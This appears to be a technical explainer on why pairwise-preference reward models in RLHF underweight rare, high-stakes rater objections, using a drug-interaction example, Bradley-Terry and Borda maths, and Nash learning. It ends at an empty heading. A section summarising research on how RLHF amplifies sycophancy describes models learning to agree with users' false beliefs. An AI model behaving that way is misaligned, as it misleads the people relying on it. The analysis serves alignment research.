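# Why reward models trained on pairwise preferences lose rare, high-stakes objections

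## How pairwise reward models are trained and which objections are at issue

A reward model gives a single score to each response an AI language model writes. Developers train it on human judgements and then adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The judgements are usually pairwise comparisons, in which a rater ("annotator" or "labeller" in many papers) reads two responses to the same prompt and records which is better.

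Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of RLHF from the standpoint of voting theory, that people recognise acceptable behaviour far better than they can define it. Comparisons became standard for this reason, so developers collect many small judgements and train a statistical model to generalise from them. This has worked well on tasks where raters largely agree. It is less clear how well it works when almost everyone is content with a response but a few people believe it could seriously hurt someone.

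### From a prompt to a trained model

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to combine two medicines. A language model picks its words partly at random, so developers can run it twice on this prompt and get two different answers, A and B. A rater reads both and chooses one. Some interfaces also record how strong the preference is. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Nathan Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from a strong preference for A, through a tie, to a strong preference for B, and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Several developers have nevertheless reduced these ratings to a binary signal before training. Meta kept some of the extra information for Llama 2 by requiring a wider gap between the two answers' scores when the rater's preference was strong. Lambert says in *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies his book that Meta removed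 this requirement for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at scale.

The stored record holds the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. The rater chooses the better of the two, but both may be wrong.

When several raters judge the same pair, someone has to combine their choices, for instance into a majority label. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, treats this as a separate step between collecting the comparisons and fitting the reward model. He adds that technical reports often explain such design choices only partially or not at all.

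To build the reward model, developers typically take a language model and add a final layer that outputs one number. Once they have fitted it to the comparisons, it can score responses that no rater has read, which is the point of the exercise, since the last step needs far more judgements than people could supply. In that step the language model (the "policy", in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning) generates responses to a large stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards the kinds of response that scored well. A penalty for moving away from the starting model holds the process in check. In symbols, training looks for the policy π that maximises

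average of r(x, y) − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, π₀ is the starting model, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities lie from the old. A larger β permits a larger departure.

### The Bradley-Terry formula and its loss

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the link between choices and scores in 1952. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes it as the default objective for reward modelling with pairwise data.

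Give each response a positive strength p, and let the chance that a judge prefers A to B equal A's share of the total, p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). A neural network more naturally produces scores that can be negative, so write each strength as e raised to the power of a score r. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by A's strength gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

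where σ is the logistic function. The chance of a choice thus depends only on the reward gap, the difference between the two scores. A gap of 0 makes the choice a coin toss. A gap of 1 gives A a 73 per cent chance, a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent, and a gap of 4 gives 98 per cent.

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each record the loss is

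loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

and training lowers its average over the data. When the chosen response leads by 2 the loss is 0.13, and when it trails by 2 the loss is 2.13, so records that contradict the current scores weigh most. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) characterises the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and draws out a consequence: adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes no predicted choice. The zero point is arbitrary. No particular score means "harmful", and danger can appear on this scale only as one response's distance below another.

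The formula also has no term for the rater. Halpern and colleagues observe that the standard method treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noisy observations of one underlying truth. That may be reasonable when two people differ over which of two summaries reads better, but it fits less well when one rater is warning about a drug.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is an alternative that keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption but needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It trains the policy directly by minimising the same loss, with each response's score set to β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the starting model.

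### What rests on comparisons in 2026

Developers no longer rely on human comparisons alone. In mathematics and programming, they mostly use automatic checks, such as a known solution or a set of test cases. For open-ended tasks, many now use rubrics, which are written criteria that an AI judge applies separately and then combines into a score. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes the drawback that rubrics depend heavily on the quality of the judge.

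AI models also make pairwise comparisons themselves, and Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, says that this eventually became the default. He estimates the cost of one human preference at $1 to more than $10, and that of an AI preference at under a cent. He also passes on a rule of thumb from early debates: human comparisons are noisy but have little bias, while AI comparisons have little noise and more bias. For rare objections the difference could matter a good deal. A large panel of people may include one who knows that two drugs interact, whereas an AI judge without that knowledge will probably miss the problem every time. (A strong model may of course know more pharmacology than most raters, so the comparison need not favour people.)

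The Chinese company DeepSeek dispensed with conventional scalar reward models in the post-training of its V4 models, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It uses rule-based checks for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it uses rubric-guided data and a generative reward model, which is a language model that reasons about a response before scoring it. DeepSeek reports that this approach needs only a minimal set of human annotations.

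NVIDIA has kept more of the older recipe. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), it ran a broad stage of training with verifiable rewards, then trained more than ten specialised "teacher" models and transferred their skills to the final model. The chat teacher went through several rounds of RLHF with a generative reward model that evaluates responses in pairs. Human choices enter such a system through the reward model's training data. NVIDIA trained the reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) on human-annotated preferences from HelpSteer3, a subset of votes from the public Arena website, and synthetic safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) follows the same recipe and compares every pair of responses sampled for a prompt.

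Less is known about the leading closed models. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during reinforcement learning among its types of text. Lambert says the exact balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown, but reports that frontier laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Some later research favours sending the hard cases to people and most of the rest to AI.

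Not every current model was trained with a Bradley-Terry reward model, and results about the Bradley-Terry loss apply directly only where developers fit scores in that way. But the same information is missing when a generative judge learns from the same records, or when developers store an AI rater's choices in the same form. Rubrics make a bigger difference because a danger written into the criteria counts without raters' votes, though someone still has to notice any danger that nobody foresaw.

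### Rare high-stakes objections

A rare high-stakes objection is a judgement that a response would cause serious harm, where few raters make the judgement or few prompts call for it. What would help depends on why the objection is rare.

Sometimes only a few raters object to a response, even though all of them understand it equally well. For example, most people may find a joke about a small religious community harmless, while a few, perhaps members of that community, see it as incitement. Asking more people will give a more precise estimate of the share who object but will not increase that share.

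In other cases, few prompts involve the danger. Almost any rater would reject an answer that helps a violent man trace the partner who left him. But if only one prompt in a hundred thousand could elicit such an answer, the data may contain no comparison on the subject. The reward model then has to extrapolate from the prompts that developers did collect. Having more raters judge those prompts doesn't fill the gap, so someone has to look for the missing prompts.

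An objection may be rare because few raters know enough to see the danger. A pharmacist may object to a response that fifty lay readers accept, and most of the fifty would probably agree with her once she explained. This kind of rarity depends on who was recruited as much as on the response, since most raters in a pool of pharmacists would raise the same objection.

An invented example, of this last sort, fixes the quantities. One thousand raters compare answers A and B to the question about combining medicines. Answer A is friendlier, and 980 raters prefer it by 1 unit of value. The other 20 notice that A omits a dangerous interaction between the drugs, and they rate it 100 units worse than B. The average value of A relative to B is

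0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 100 = 0.98 − 2.00 = −1.02

so B is the better answer on average, although 98 per cent of the raters prefer A. The verdict does not hang on the exact figure of 100, because B comes out ahead whenever the 20 put the harm above 49 units. It does hang on two stipulations: that the interaction is real, and that a unit means the same thing to every rater, which nobody knows how to guarantee in practice. It also takes average value as the standard, and someone who thinks that each rater should simply have one vote would choose A. The 20 are also easy to miss altogether. A panel of five raters drawn at random from the thousand would contain none of them about 90 per cent of the time.

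A dissenting 2 per cent could also reflect ordinary differences in taste, or mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that preferences are judgements people make under instructions, time pressure and ambiguity. Two reasonable raters may disagree because one likes a warm tone and the other likes brevity. Raters also misread answers, press the wrong button, or reward a false answer for its confident manner. All of these leave the same kind of record as a rater's warning about a lethal combination of drugs.

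One way to separate them is to imagine the dissenting rater explaining her choice to the others. If she had made a mistake, she would withdraw her choice on rereading. If it was a matter of taste, the others would understand her reason but keep their own preference, and no one would be harmed. If her objection was based on knowledge, it ought to change some of their minds. The test is less decisive for objections based on values, such as the one to the joke, because people can understand the alleged harm and still deny that it is serious. An objection can also be wrong, since raters can be overcautious. It differs from a mistake or a matter of taste because it is a claim about harm to someone, and wrongly overruling it would have serious consequences.

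How much weight a developer should give the 20 also depends on what raters are for, and Coyne distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' own judgement to new cases, so the designers are free to overrule them. They may supply evidence, about a fact or about what the community believes. Or they may have authority, as a representative sample of the public, to decide how a system should behave. For factual questions, Coyne allows that reducing the votes to a single yes or no may be defensible, by the Marquis de Condorcet's reasoning that if judges are independent and each is more often right than wrong, a large majority of them is very likely right. The medicine example violates the condition because the 980 failed to notice the interaction, so their number is no evidence that A is safe. Treating raters as an authority helps little more here, since a representative public can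 decide how friendly an assistant should be but cannot settle by vote whether two drugs interact.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Mathematical results, such as a link between Bradley-Terry training and the Borda score of voting theory, establish what a reward model would learn from unlimited data under stated assumptions. They can prove that information is missing even when nobody has made an error, but not how often the loss matters in practice. Published training pipelines are evidence of how developers handled disagreement before fitting the model, but they seldom reveal what the discarded judgements were about. Studies of raters can show who disagrees, how often, and whether the pattern looks like noise. However, most disagreement is not about serious harm, so a high rate of disagreement does not by itself mean that many warnings were lost.

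Training experiments give better evidence of cause and effect, because researchers can change the reward model or its data and compare the results. But researchers often construct the minority group in the data themselves, making it larger and better labelled than a real one would be. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o involved a release decision about a widely used product, which these experiments lack. A single case like this can show how OpenAI weighed human warnings against aggregate measures of preference, but it cannot isolate the reward model's effect.

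## What Bradley-Terry training does with a minority's objection

In the medicine example, 980 raters prefer the friendlier answer A, while the 20 who noticed the drug interaction prefer B, the better answer on average. Bradley-Terry training on these records still scores A well above B, and the size of the gap does not depend on how dangerous the interaction is.

### The reward gap in the medicine example

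Write g for the reward gap, A's score minus B's. Each of the 980 records adds −log σ(g) to the loss and each of the 20 adds −log σ(−g), so

total loss = −980 log σ(g) − 20 log σ(−g)

Training adjusts g in small steps that lower this total, and the slope of the loss determines how strongly each record pulls on g. A record in A's favour pulls g up with strength 1 − σ(g), and a record in B's favour pulls it down with strength σ(g). Because σ is always between 0 and 1, each record's pull is always weaker than 1.

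At the start, when g is 0, every record pulls with strength 0.5, so A's side wins by 490 to 10 and the gap widens. As it widens, the 980 pull less and the 20 pull more. The gap stops moving when the two sides balance:

980 × (1 − σ(g)) = 20 × σ(g)

This happens at σ(g) = 0.98, where 980 × 0.02 and 20 × 0.98 both equal 19.6. The gap is then

g = ln(0.98 / 0.02) = ln 49 = 3.89

in favour of A. Each objector now pulls 49 times as hard as each of the others, but she is already within 2 per cent of the most that any record can exert.

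The calculation doesn't use the figure of 100 units for the harm. If the harm were 10,000 units, A would be worse than B by 199.02 units on average, but the gap would still be 3.89. It would also be 3.89 if the 20 had only disliked A's tone.

Inconsistency in raters' choices gives the reward model little information about the severity of an objection. People choose less reliably when two options seem close, so a rater who sees a grave danger in A should reject it more consistently than one who is mildly annoyed by it. Suppose each rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to her own values. The 980 raters who prefer A by one unit then choose it only 73 per cent of the time. If the other 20 prefer B by one unit, the learned reward gap between A and B settles at 0.95. If they prefer B by 100 units, or by 10,000, it settles at 0.93. Severity changes the gap by less than 0.03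 because a rater who already rejects A every time cannot reject it more often.

Asking raters how strongly they feel doesn't solve the problem either if developers use the answers as Meta did for Llama 2, by subtracting a margin from the reward gap inside the loss. The pull of each record still cannot reach 1. Even if the 20 objectors get an unlimited margin and the other 980 get none, the reward gap at which the two sides balance falls only from ln 49 (3.89) to ln 48 (3.87). To put B ahead, a developer would have to count each objection more than 49 times, and would first have to know which objections deserved the extra weight.

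In least-squares fitting of numerical ratings, by contrast, a record's pull on the estimate grows in proportion to its distance from the estimate, without limit. If the raters reported their values for A relative to B, the estimate would settle at the mean, which is −1.02, or −199.02 for the graver harm. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove the general result that least-squares regression on values converges to average utility (the mean of the values that different raters place on a response). Least squares does require raters to put numbers on a common scale.

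### Why the scores follow the Borda rule

When a prompt has more than two candidate responses, the outcome depends on how each one fares against all the others. A response's Borda score, named after the voting rule Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century, is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another of the candidates. Bradley-Terry training ranks the responses by Borda score, provided that comparisons are unlimited, every response can receive any score, and the best fit is finite.

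Halpern and colleagues give a short proof, which extends the balancing argument above. Take a response y and one opponent z, and let P be the share of raters who prefer y. Their records pull y's score up with strength 1 − σ(r(y) − r(z)), and the remaining share, 1 − P, pull it down with strength σ(r(y) − r(z)). The net pull simplifies to

P − σ(r(y) − r(z))

which is the actual share preferring y minus the share that the current scores predict. At the best fit, the net pull on y, averaged over all opponents, must be zero, or moving y's score would lower the loss further. So

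average of P over opponents = average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over opponents

The left side is y's Borda score. The right side is f(r(y)), where r(y) is y's learned score and f(t) is the average of σ(t − r(z)) over every response z in the pool. The function f is the same for every response and increases with t, because each term in the average does. One response therefore has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher learned score.

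The result is much older than language models. Ernst Zermelo introduced the model and a procedure for fitting it in 1929, according to *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022). He wanted to rank players from tournament results, and in that setting the equation means that each player's expected number of wins under the fitted strengths equals the number actually won. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation from Zermelo through Bradley and Terry to later authors, who all assumed that the data followed the model. Anderson and three co-authors stated the link to Borda voting in roughly its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to RLHF. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) adds that Henry Daniels connected the model in 1969 to a method now recognisable as a form of PageRank, which ranks web pages by their links.

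Small panels may not produce a finite fit. In 1957, Lester Ford found the condition for one, which *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) describes as necessary and sufficient. However one divides the responses into two groups, each group must win at least one comparison against the other. A panel of five with no objector breaks this condition because all five choose A. Every increase in the gap between the scores then lowers the loss, so no finite fit exists. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a single finite solution and leaves the Borda ranking intact.

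Real reward models compute scores from shared parameters, so fitting one comparison changes the scores of many other responses. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and co-authors that, in a model linear in fixed features, response X can score below response Y even when every rater prefers X. For a deployed system, the theorem describes the scores that the loss favours, and the actual scores may depart from them in either direction. The network also pools scattered judgements on similar prompts, since no developer collects a thousand judgements per prompt. An objection that 2 per cent of raters would make therefore appears in roughly 2 per cent of the relevant records.

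### Hidden context and the flattening of extremes

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the rater's identity, momentary slips and, if a developer merges data collected for different purposes, the instruction the rater was following. In the medicine example, the hidden context is whether the rater knows about the interaction. A reward model with a single output must combine the judgements made under all these conditions into one score, and the Borda theorem gives the rule for combining them.

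Siththaranjan and colleagues give a hypothetical example. A company builds an assistant to help American high-school students apply to college, and asks its customers which responses they find helpful. Some responses mention the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and prefer responses that cover something else, so training makes the assistant mention the grant less. The majority gains slightly, while poorer students lose information they need to see how they could afford college. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that richer customers might make up 80 per cent of the total. If all of them prefer responses that leave out the grant and all the others prefer responses that mention it, leaving it out earns a reward that is higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Yet mentioning the grant would raise average utility if it helped a poorer student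 more than four times as much as it bothered a richer one.

The two examples call for different remedies. An assistant given a student's family income could mention the grant only to those who need it, so revealing the hidden context would solve part of the problem. The drug combination is dangerous no matter which rater reads the answer, so tailoring the answer to the 980 would only give them the worse advice more reliably.

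Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove an identity that locates the point at which severity drops out. For each rater i, let Fᵢ(v) be the share of the pool that she values below v, with ties counting half. (Statisticians call this a cumulative distribution function.) Then

Borda score of y = average over raters of Fᵢ(the value rater i gives y)

Average utility would use each rater's values directly, but the Borda score first converts them into positions in her own ranking of the pool. In a pool of ten, her worst response gets 0.05 and her best gets 0.95, whether the worst is slightly dull or could kill someone. If 20 raters in a thousand move a response from the top of their rankings to the bottom, its Borda score falls by 0.018, the largest drop they can cause.

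If a rater's values for the pool roughly follow a bell curve, F is S-shaped. It is steep in the middle, where most responses lie, and almost flat at both ends. So slightly improving an ordinary response can raise its Borda score more than removing a lethal error raises the score of a terrible one.

The flattening affects extreme benefits too, as in a small simulation by the same researchers. Its responses are numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, every rater values a response at its own number. From 0.8 upwards, half the raters value it at twice its number and half at zero. Average utility rises with the number across the whole range, but the Borda score drops at 0.8 from about 0.90 to about 0.45. The learned scores closely followed the Borda score. This is a toy problem, but it suggests that ordinary training can come close to the theorem's ideal when the scores are flexible enough.

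Learned scores do rank responses by average utility under some conditions. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this happens if raters' deviations from a response's average utility have the same distribution for every response and are independent from one response to the next. They also assume that small differences in average utility shift some choices, a technical condition that normal and uniform distributions satisfy. These conditions may hold approximately where raters differ through carelessness or small matters of taste, which could be one reason pairwise training has worked so well for ordinary helpfulness.

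A rare grave harm violates these conditions about as badly as possible. If B's value is fixed at zero for everyone, its deviations from the mean are all zero, while A's are +2.02 for 980 raters and −98.98 for the other 20. Only A has a long tail, and that tail is the harm the minority objects to. When the conditions fail, no other method of fitting the same comparisons can reliably recover average utility either.

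### Does Borda protect minorities by favouring compromises?

Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda rewards broad acceptability and penalises polarising responses, so the winner is often a compromise to which no group strongly objects. Critics of the rule usually complain that it favours bland answers too much. One might therefore expect a reward model to avoid responses that alarm part of the population, which seems to contradict the argument above.

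An example that Siththaranjan and colleagues built for another purpose supports this expectation. Sixty per cent of raters value response X at 10 and the rest at 0. Ninety per cent value Y at 3 and the rest at 1. Everyone values Z at 2. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in every pair a majority prefers the response with the higher average. Yet Y has the highest Borda score, at 0.60, against 0.57 for X and 0.33 for Z, so the 40 per cent who value X at 0 have kept it from ranking first.

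The 20 raters in the medicine example are a much smaller group. To give them the best possible chance, we can add an answer C that is as friendly as A but includes the warning. Suppose that a share 1 − p of raters find the warning slightly tiresome and rank the answers A, C, B. The remaining share p know about the interaction and rank them C, B, A. C looks like the compromise that Borda should favour. A wins a share 1 − p of its comparisons with each of the other two answers. C wins a share p of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with B. Leaving out comparisons of an answer with itself, the Borda scores are therefore 1 − p for A, (1 + p)/2 for C and p/2 for B.

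| Share who object to A | A | C | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 33.3% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

C wins only when (1 + p)/2 exceeds 1 − p, that is, when p exceeds one third. This is better for the minority than a direct vote between A and C, which it would lose if p were below one half. But a minority of 2 per cent still loses, even though the safe answer would be only slightly worse for the majority.

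Adding C makes the model underestimate how many raters prefer B to A. With a minority of 2 per cent, solving the balance equations for all three answers puts A ahead of C by 3.20 and C ahead of B by 3.93. Because each answer has a single score, A's lead over B is the sum of these gaps, 7.13, compared with 3.89 when A and B were the only answers. The fitted model therefore predicts that fewer than one rater in a thousand prefers B to A, when the true number is 20.

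The threshold depends partly on the majority's attitude to the warning. If some of the 98 per cent prefer C to A, perhaps because they like a careful answer, and all of them still rank B last, C wins once fewer than about 52 per cent of this majority prefer A to C. A small minority can therefore decide a near tie, and if most people are indifferent to an added warning, Borda will add it. But Borda will not impose a slight inconvenience on most raters to spare a few people a grave harm.

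The threshold also depends on what else is in the pool. If a share b of the responses resemble B, and the rest resemble A or C, C wins when p exceeds (1 − b)/2. The threshold is again one third if the pool is split equally among the three, and a quarter if half of it resembles B. For C to win with objectors at 2 per cent, more than 96 per cent of the pool would have to resemble B. The value of b reflects how often the language model happened to produce each kind of answer, so nobody chooses it for a moral reason. Halpern and colleagues discuss this sensitivity to near-duplicates at length, because language models readily generate many paraphrases of one answer. They describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses from crowded regions of the pool. This would make the threshold less arbitrary but wouldn't bring it near 2 per cent.

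Strategic voting may weaken the protection that larger minorities get. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that raters under the Borda rule can have an incentive to misreport their preferences. When objectors make up 40 per cent of raters, C beats A by 0.70 to 0.60. If the other 60 per cent pretend to rank C last, its score falls to 0.40 and A wins. The objectors can't lower A's score in the same way, because they already rank A last.

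### When rare losses do force large score differences

One recent result seems to show that rare rejections can outweigh a large majority. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study mathematically why language models often become more inclined to agree with users' false beliefs after training on preferences. They divide the responses to a prompt into those that agree with the user's mistake and those that correct it. Their Lemma 8 shows that the agreeing responses can have the lower average score even when raters nearly always prefer them. For any small failure rate η, they construct such a case in which the agreeing response wins at least a share 1 − η of the comparisons.

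The construction splits the agreeing responses into a typical set and a rare set. Set the score of every correcting response to zero. A typical agreeing response beats a correction with probability p, close to 1, so its score is ln(p/(1 − p)). A rare one wins with probability q, close to 0, so its score is ln(q/(1 − q)). If the rare set makes up a share α of the group, the group's average score is

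(1 − α) × ln(p/(1 − p)) + α × ln(q/(1 − q))

As q approaches zero, the second logarithm falls without limit, so its term eventually outweighs the first, however small α is. The win rate hardly changes, because the rare set contributes almost nothing to it.

The lemma doesn't contradict the medicine calculation, because it concerns a rare set of responses that almost every rater must reject. In the medicine calculation, only two per cent of raters object, so they cannot bring A's chance of winning below 98 per cent, and the score depends on that chance. The lemma applies to objections that are rare because few responses or prompts involve the danger, though nearly anyone would recognise it, as with the answer that helps a violent man find his former partner. If developers collect comparisons on such answers, a Bradley-Terry model can push their scores very far down.

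The rare responses' scores may have to be extremely low to reverse an average. If the rare set is 2 per cent of the group and p is 0.98, the typical responses contribute 3.81 to the average, and the rare ones must score below about −190 to outweigh that. This corresponds to winning fewer than one comparison in 10⁸². No data set could establish such a rate, and any penalty on large scores would stop the fit long before that point. The lemma shows that average scores can't be safely inferred from win rates, but it gives little reason to expect rare losses to dominate in practice when the majority is this large.

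It also assumes that a single set of Bradley-Terry scores reproduces every preference probability exactly. The log-odds of A over B must then equal the log-odds of A over C plus those of C over B. The three medicine answers break this rule because everyone prefers C to B, which makes the log-odds for that pair infinite, while those of A over B are only 3.89. Mixing groups with different rankings will often break it too. In a separate four-response example from Shapira and colleagues where the rule fails, the average log-odds favour the agreeing responses over the others by about 0.32, but the best Bradley-Terry fit scores them about 0.07 lower.

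### The danger of following the strongest preferences

Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous", and they do not conclude that reward models should simply follow average utility. If 999 raters prefer A by one unit and a single rater claims that A is 1,000 units worse than B, that one rater gives B the higher average. She may be a pharmacist who has noticed a real problem, or she may have misread the answer, want to suppress a political view she hates, or always use the top of the scale.

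The limit on each comparison's influence guards against all of these people, but it also lets the majority outweigh the pharmacist. Removing it would require trusting raters' own reports of severity, which would reward those who exaggerate. Checking an objection's factual claims is at least another way to tell the pharmacist from the others, since anyone with a drug reference can look up whether the two medicines interact.

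## What comparison data cannot reveal and what policy training adds

Pairwise comparison records do not include how much was at stake, so populations that need opposite answers can produce identical records. The Bradley-Terry loss also limits how much any one record can affect a score, but a different loss would not recover the missing information, because every fitting method starts from the same records.

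### Two populations with the same choices

Siththaranjan and colleagues use a small example to prove that comparison data can fail to reveal which response has the higher average value. Every rater values response A at 0. In one population, half the raters value response B at 3 and half at −1, so B's average is +1 and B is better. In the other, half value B at 1 and half at −3, so B's average is −1 and A is better. Each rater picks the response she values more, so B wins half of its comparisons in both populations, and no amount of comparison data can distinguish them. Whatever ranking a method learns from this data will be wrong for at least one population.

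Their Theorem 3.4 applies to any learning method that always produces the same scores from the same data. Even if the method receives unlimited comparisons of every pair of responses, each recording only the choice of a rater drawn at random, there is some population for which its ranking differs from the ranking by average utility. The theorem assumes nothing about the loss or the size of the network, so changing them doesn't avoid the problem. Choosing at random wouldn't help either, since a method that ranks B first with any fixed probability is wrong at least half the time about one of the two populations.

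If the 20 objectors in the medicine example merely disliked A's tone, by 1 unit each, the comparison records would be the same, but A would now be the better answer on average, by 0.96 units.

Halpern and colleagues explain that the ambiguity remains even when people choose inconsistently, unless the probability of choosing an option rises linearly with the difference in value. The Bradley-Terry curve flattens at both ends, so a few very strong preferences can balance many weak ones in the total choices even when the strong ones matter more for overall welfare.

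### Distortion and Nash learning

The theorem leaves open how bad the mistakes can be. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this with distortion, a quantity from voting theory. Distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over populations. A distortion of 1 means the method's policy is always as good as the best possible one, while a distortion of 5 means users might get only a fifth of the average utility they could have had.

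In their model, every utility lies between 0 and 1, and each rater follows her own Bradley-Terry formula, choosing x over y with probability σ(η(u(x) − u(y))), where η measures how reliably her choices follow her values. At η = 10, a rater who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.995 per cent of the time.

If each rater supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

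(η/2) × (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η)

when there are many possible responses. This is about 5 at η = 10. The proof uses a small minority who value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0. The majority value the special response at 0 and all the others at some tiny amount. One can choose that amount so that every response wins exactly half its comparisons. With a minority of 2 per cent and η = 10, it is about 0.004. The special response then has an average utility of 0.02 and each of the others 0.004, but the data consist of coin tosses and give no hint of which response is special.

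Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and co-authors proposed in 2024, achieves this bound. It models how often raters prefer each response to each other one, instead of giving each response a single score. Training then resembles a game between two policies, in which each is trained to produce responses that raters prefer to the other's. At the equilibrium, no rival policy produces responses that raters prefer more than half the time. This is useful when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because the equilibrium policy mixes the three responses, whereas single scores would contradict at least one of these preferences. In practice, developers approximate the equilibrium by training a policy against versions of itself.

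The bounds below are for large η. The last column applies when the trained policy must stay within a fixed KL divergence of the starting model.

| Method | No limit on departure | Limited departure |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per rater | at least η/2 | at least η/2 |
| Nash learning | η/2 | η/2 |
| Bradley-Terry reward model | between η and η²/4 | grows exponentially with η, or has no bound |

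The exponential entry comes from a population in which Bradley-Terry training favours a tiny minority at everyone else's expense. Suppose η = 10 and there are three responses, a, b and c. Two raters in 10,000 value b at 1 and the other responses at 0. Everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b loses slightly less often because its two supporters choose it every time. If almost all the comparisons involve c, b gets a higher score than a. Suppose also that the starting model hardly ever writes c and training cannot move it far. Training can then only shift the model between a and b, and it favours b, whose average utility is 0.0002, compared with about 0.1 for a.

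This requires c to appear in the comparisons roughly 21,000 times as often as a or b, while the model almost never produces it. Developers who draw their comparisons from the model itself would avoid such an extreme mismatch, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly Bradley-Terry training can do with comparisons drawn that way. Halpern and colleagues also list a 2026 follow-up, co-written by Haghtalab, that describes RLHF in its title as "a decent utilitarian aligner". The exponential bound is probably best read as a warning about mismatched data.

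### Why a better worst case does not protect 2 per cent

Nash learning has the best possible guarantee, but it would still select A, the dangerous answer about medicines. Its equilibrium puts all the probability on a response that beats every other by a majority, and raters prefer A to B by 980 to 20. Adding C, the friendly answer with a warning, doesn't help, because 98 per cent of raters also prefer A to C. Nash learning protects the objecting minority less than Bradley-Terry training does. With A, B and C equally common in the pool, Bradley-Terry training switches to C once objectors exceed a third of raters, while Nash learning switches only once they exceed half.

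The guarantee also weakens as the stakes rise. On a scale from 0 to 1, the medicine example's harm of 100 units becomes 1 and the majority's mild preference of 1 unit becomes 0.01. If that preference still makes a rater choose A 73 per cent of the time, η must be 100. The best guarantee then allows a loss by a factor of 50. If the harm were 10,000 units, it would allow a factor of 5,000. In the 100-unit example, choosing A actually loses only a factor of about 2, since B's average is 0.02 and A's is 0.0098.

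Even a ratio near 1 can hide the harm to objectors. Suppose the majority value A at 0.51 and B at 0.50, while the objectors still value A at 0 and B at 1. The averages are 0.4998 for A and 0.51 for B. Choosing A gives a ratio of 1.02, which looks excellent, but the 20 objectors are exactly as badly off as before. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey and Tamez, 2026) notes that Nash learning optimises over the whole population, so its welfare guarantee does not extend to subgroups of users.

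### What richer questions can recover

The impossibility results assume that the learner sees one anonymous choice at a time. Asking the same rater a second question gives the learner information that single choices lack. Suppose two populations split evenly between A and B, one because everybody is indifferent and the other because two camps feel strongly. If each rater judges the pair twice, the indifferent raters will repeat their first choice about half the time, while the committed raters will almost always repeat theirs.

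Halpern and colleagues report stronger results from Chidambaram and co-authors and from Ge and co-authors, which show that two comparisons per rater are enough, under mild conditions, to identify the whole distribution of rater types when each rater's values are a weighted sum of a response's features. A developer who knew that distribution could pursue goals other than maximizing average value, for example by preferring a response worth 2 to everyone over one worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the rest. Cherapanamjeri and co-authors identify the distribution almost completely, also under structural assumptions, by asking raters to choose the best of three responses.

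However, collecting several comparisons from each rater can help only if the learner uses which answers came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound still applies to both Nash learning and Bradley-Terry training when each rater makes two or more comparisons, because both methods pool the choices without using information about who made them.

Repetition also recovers mild preferences far more easily than extreme ones. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) is about estimating average utility in a model where each user has her own bounded utilities. The bound matters because it limits how extreme a preference can be. A rater who prefers B by 1 unit will choose A about once in four comparisons, so a handful of repeats gives a rough estimate. A rater who prefers B by 10 units will choose A about once in 22,000.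 Distinguishing her from a rater who prefers B by 100 units would require asking each of them the same question tens of thousands of times.

Response times are easier to collect, since an interface can record them without asking annotators anything. According to Halpern and colleagues, they can provide information about preference intensity that a binary label discards. It is less clear that they would identify grave objections. A pharmacist who stops to check a drug interaction takes longer than a lay reader who likes the friendlier answer, and her delay could look like indifference.

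### Asking what an improvement is worth

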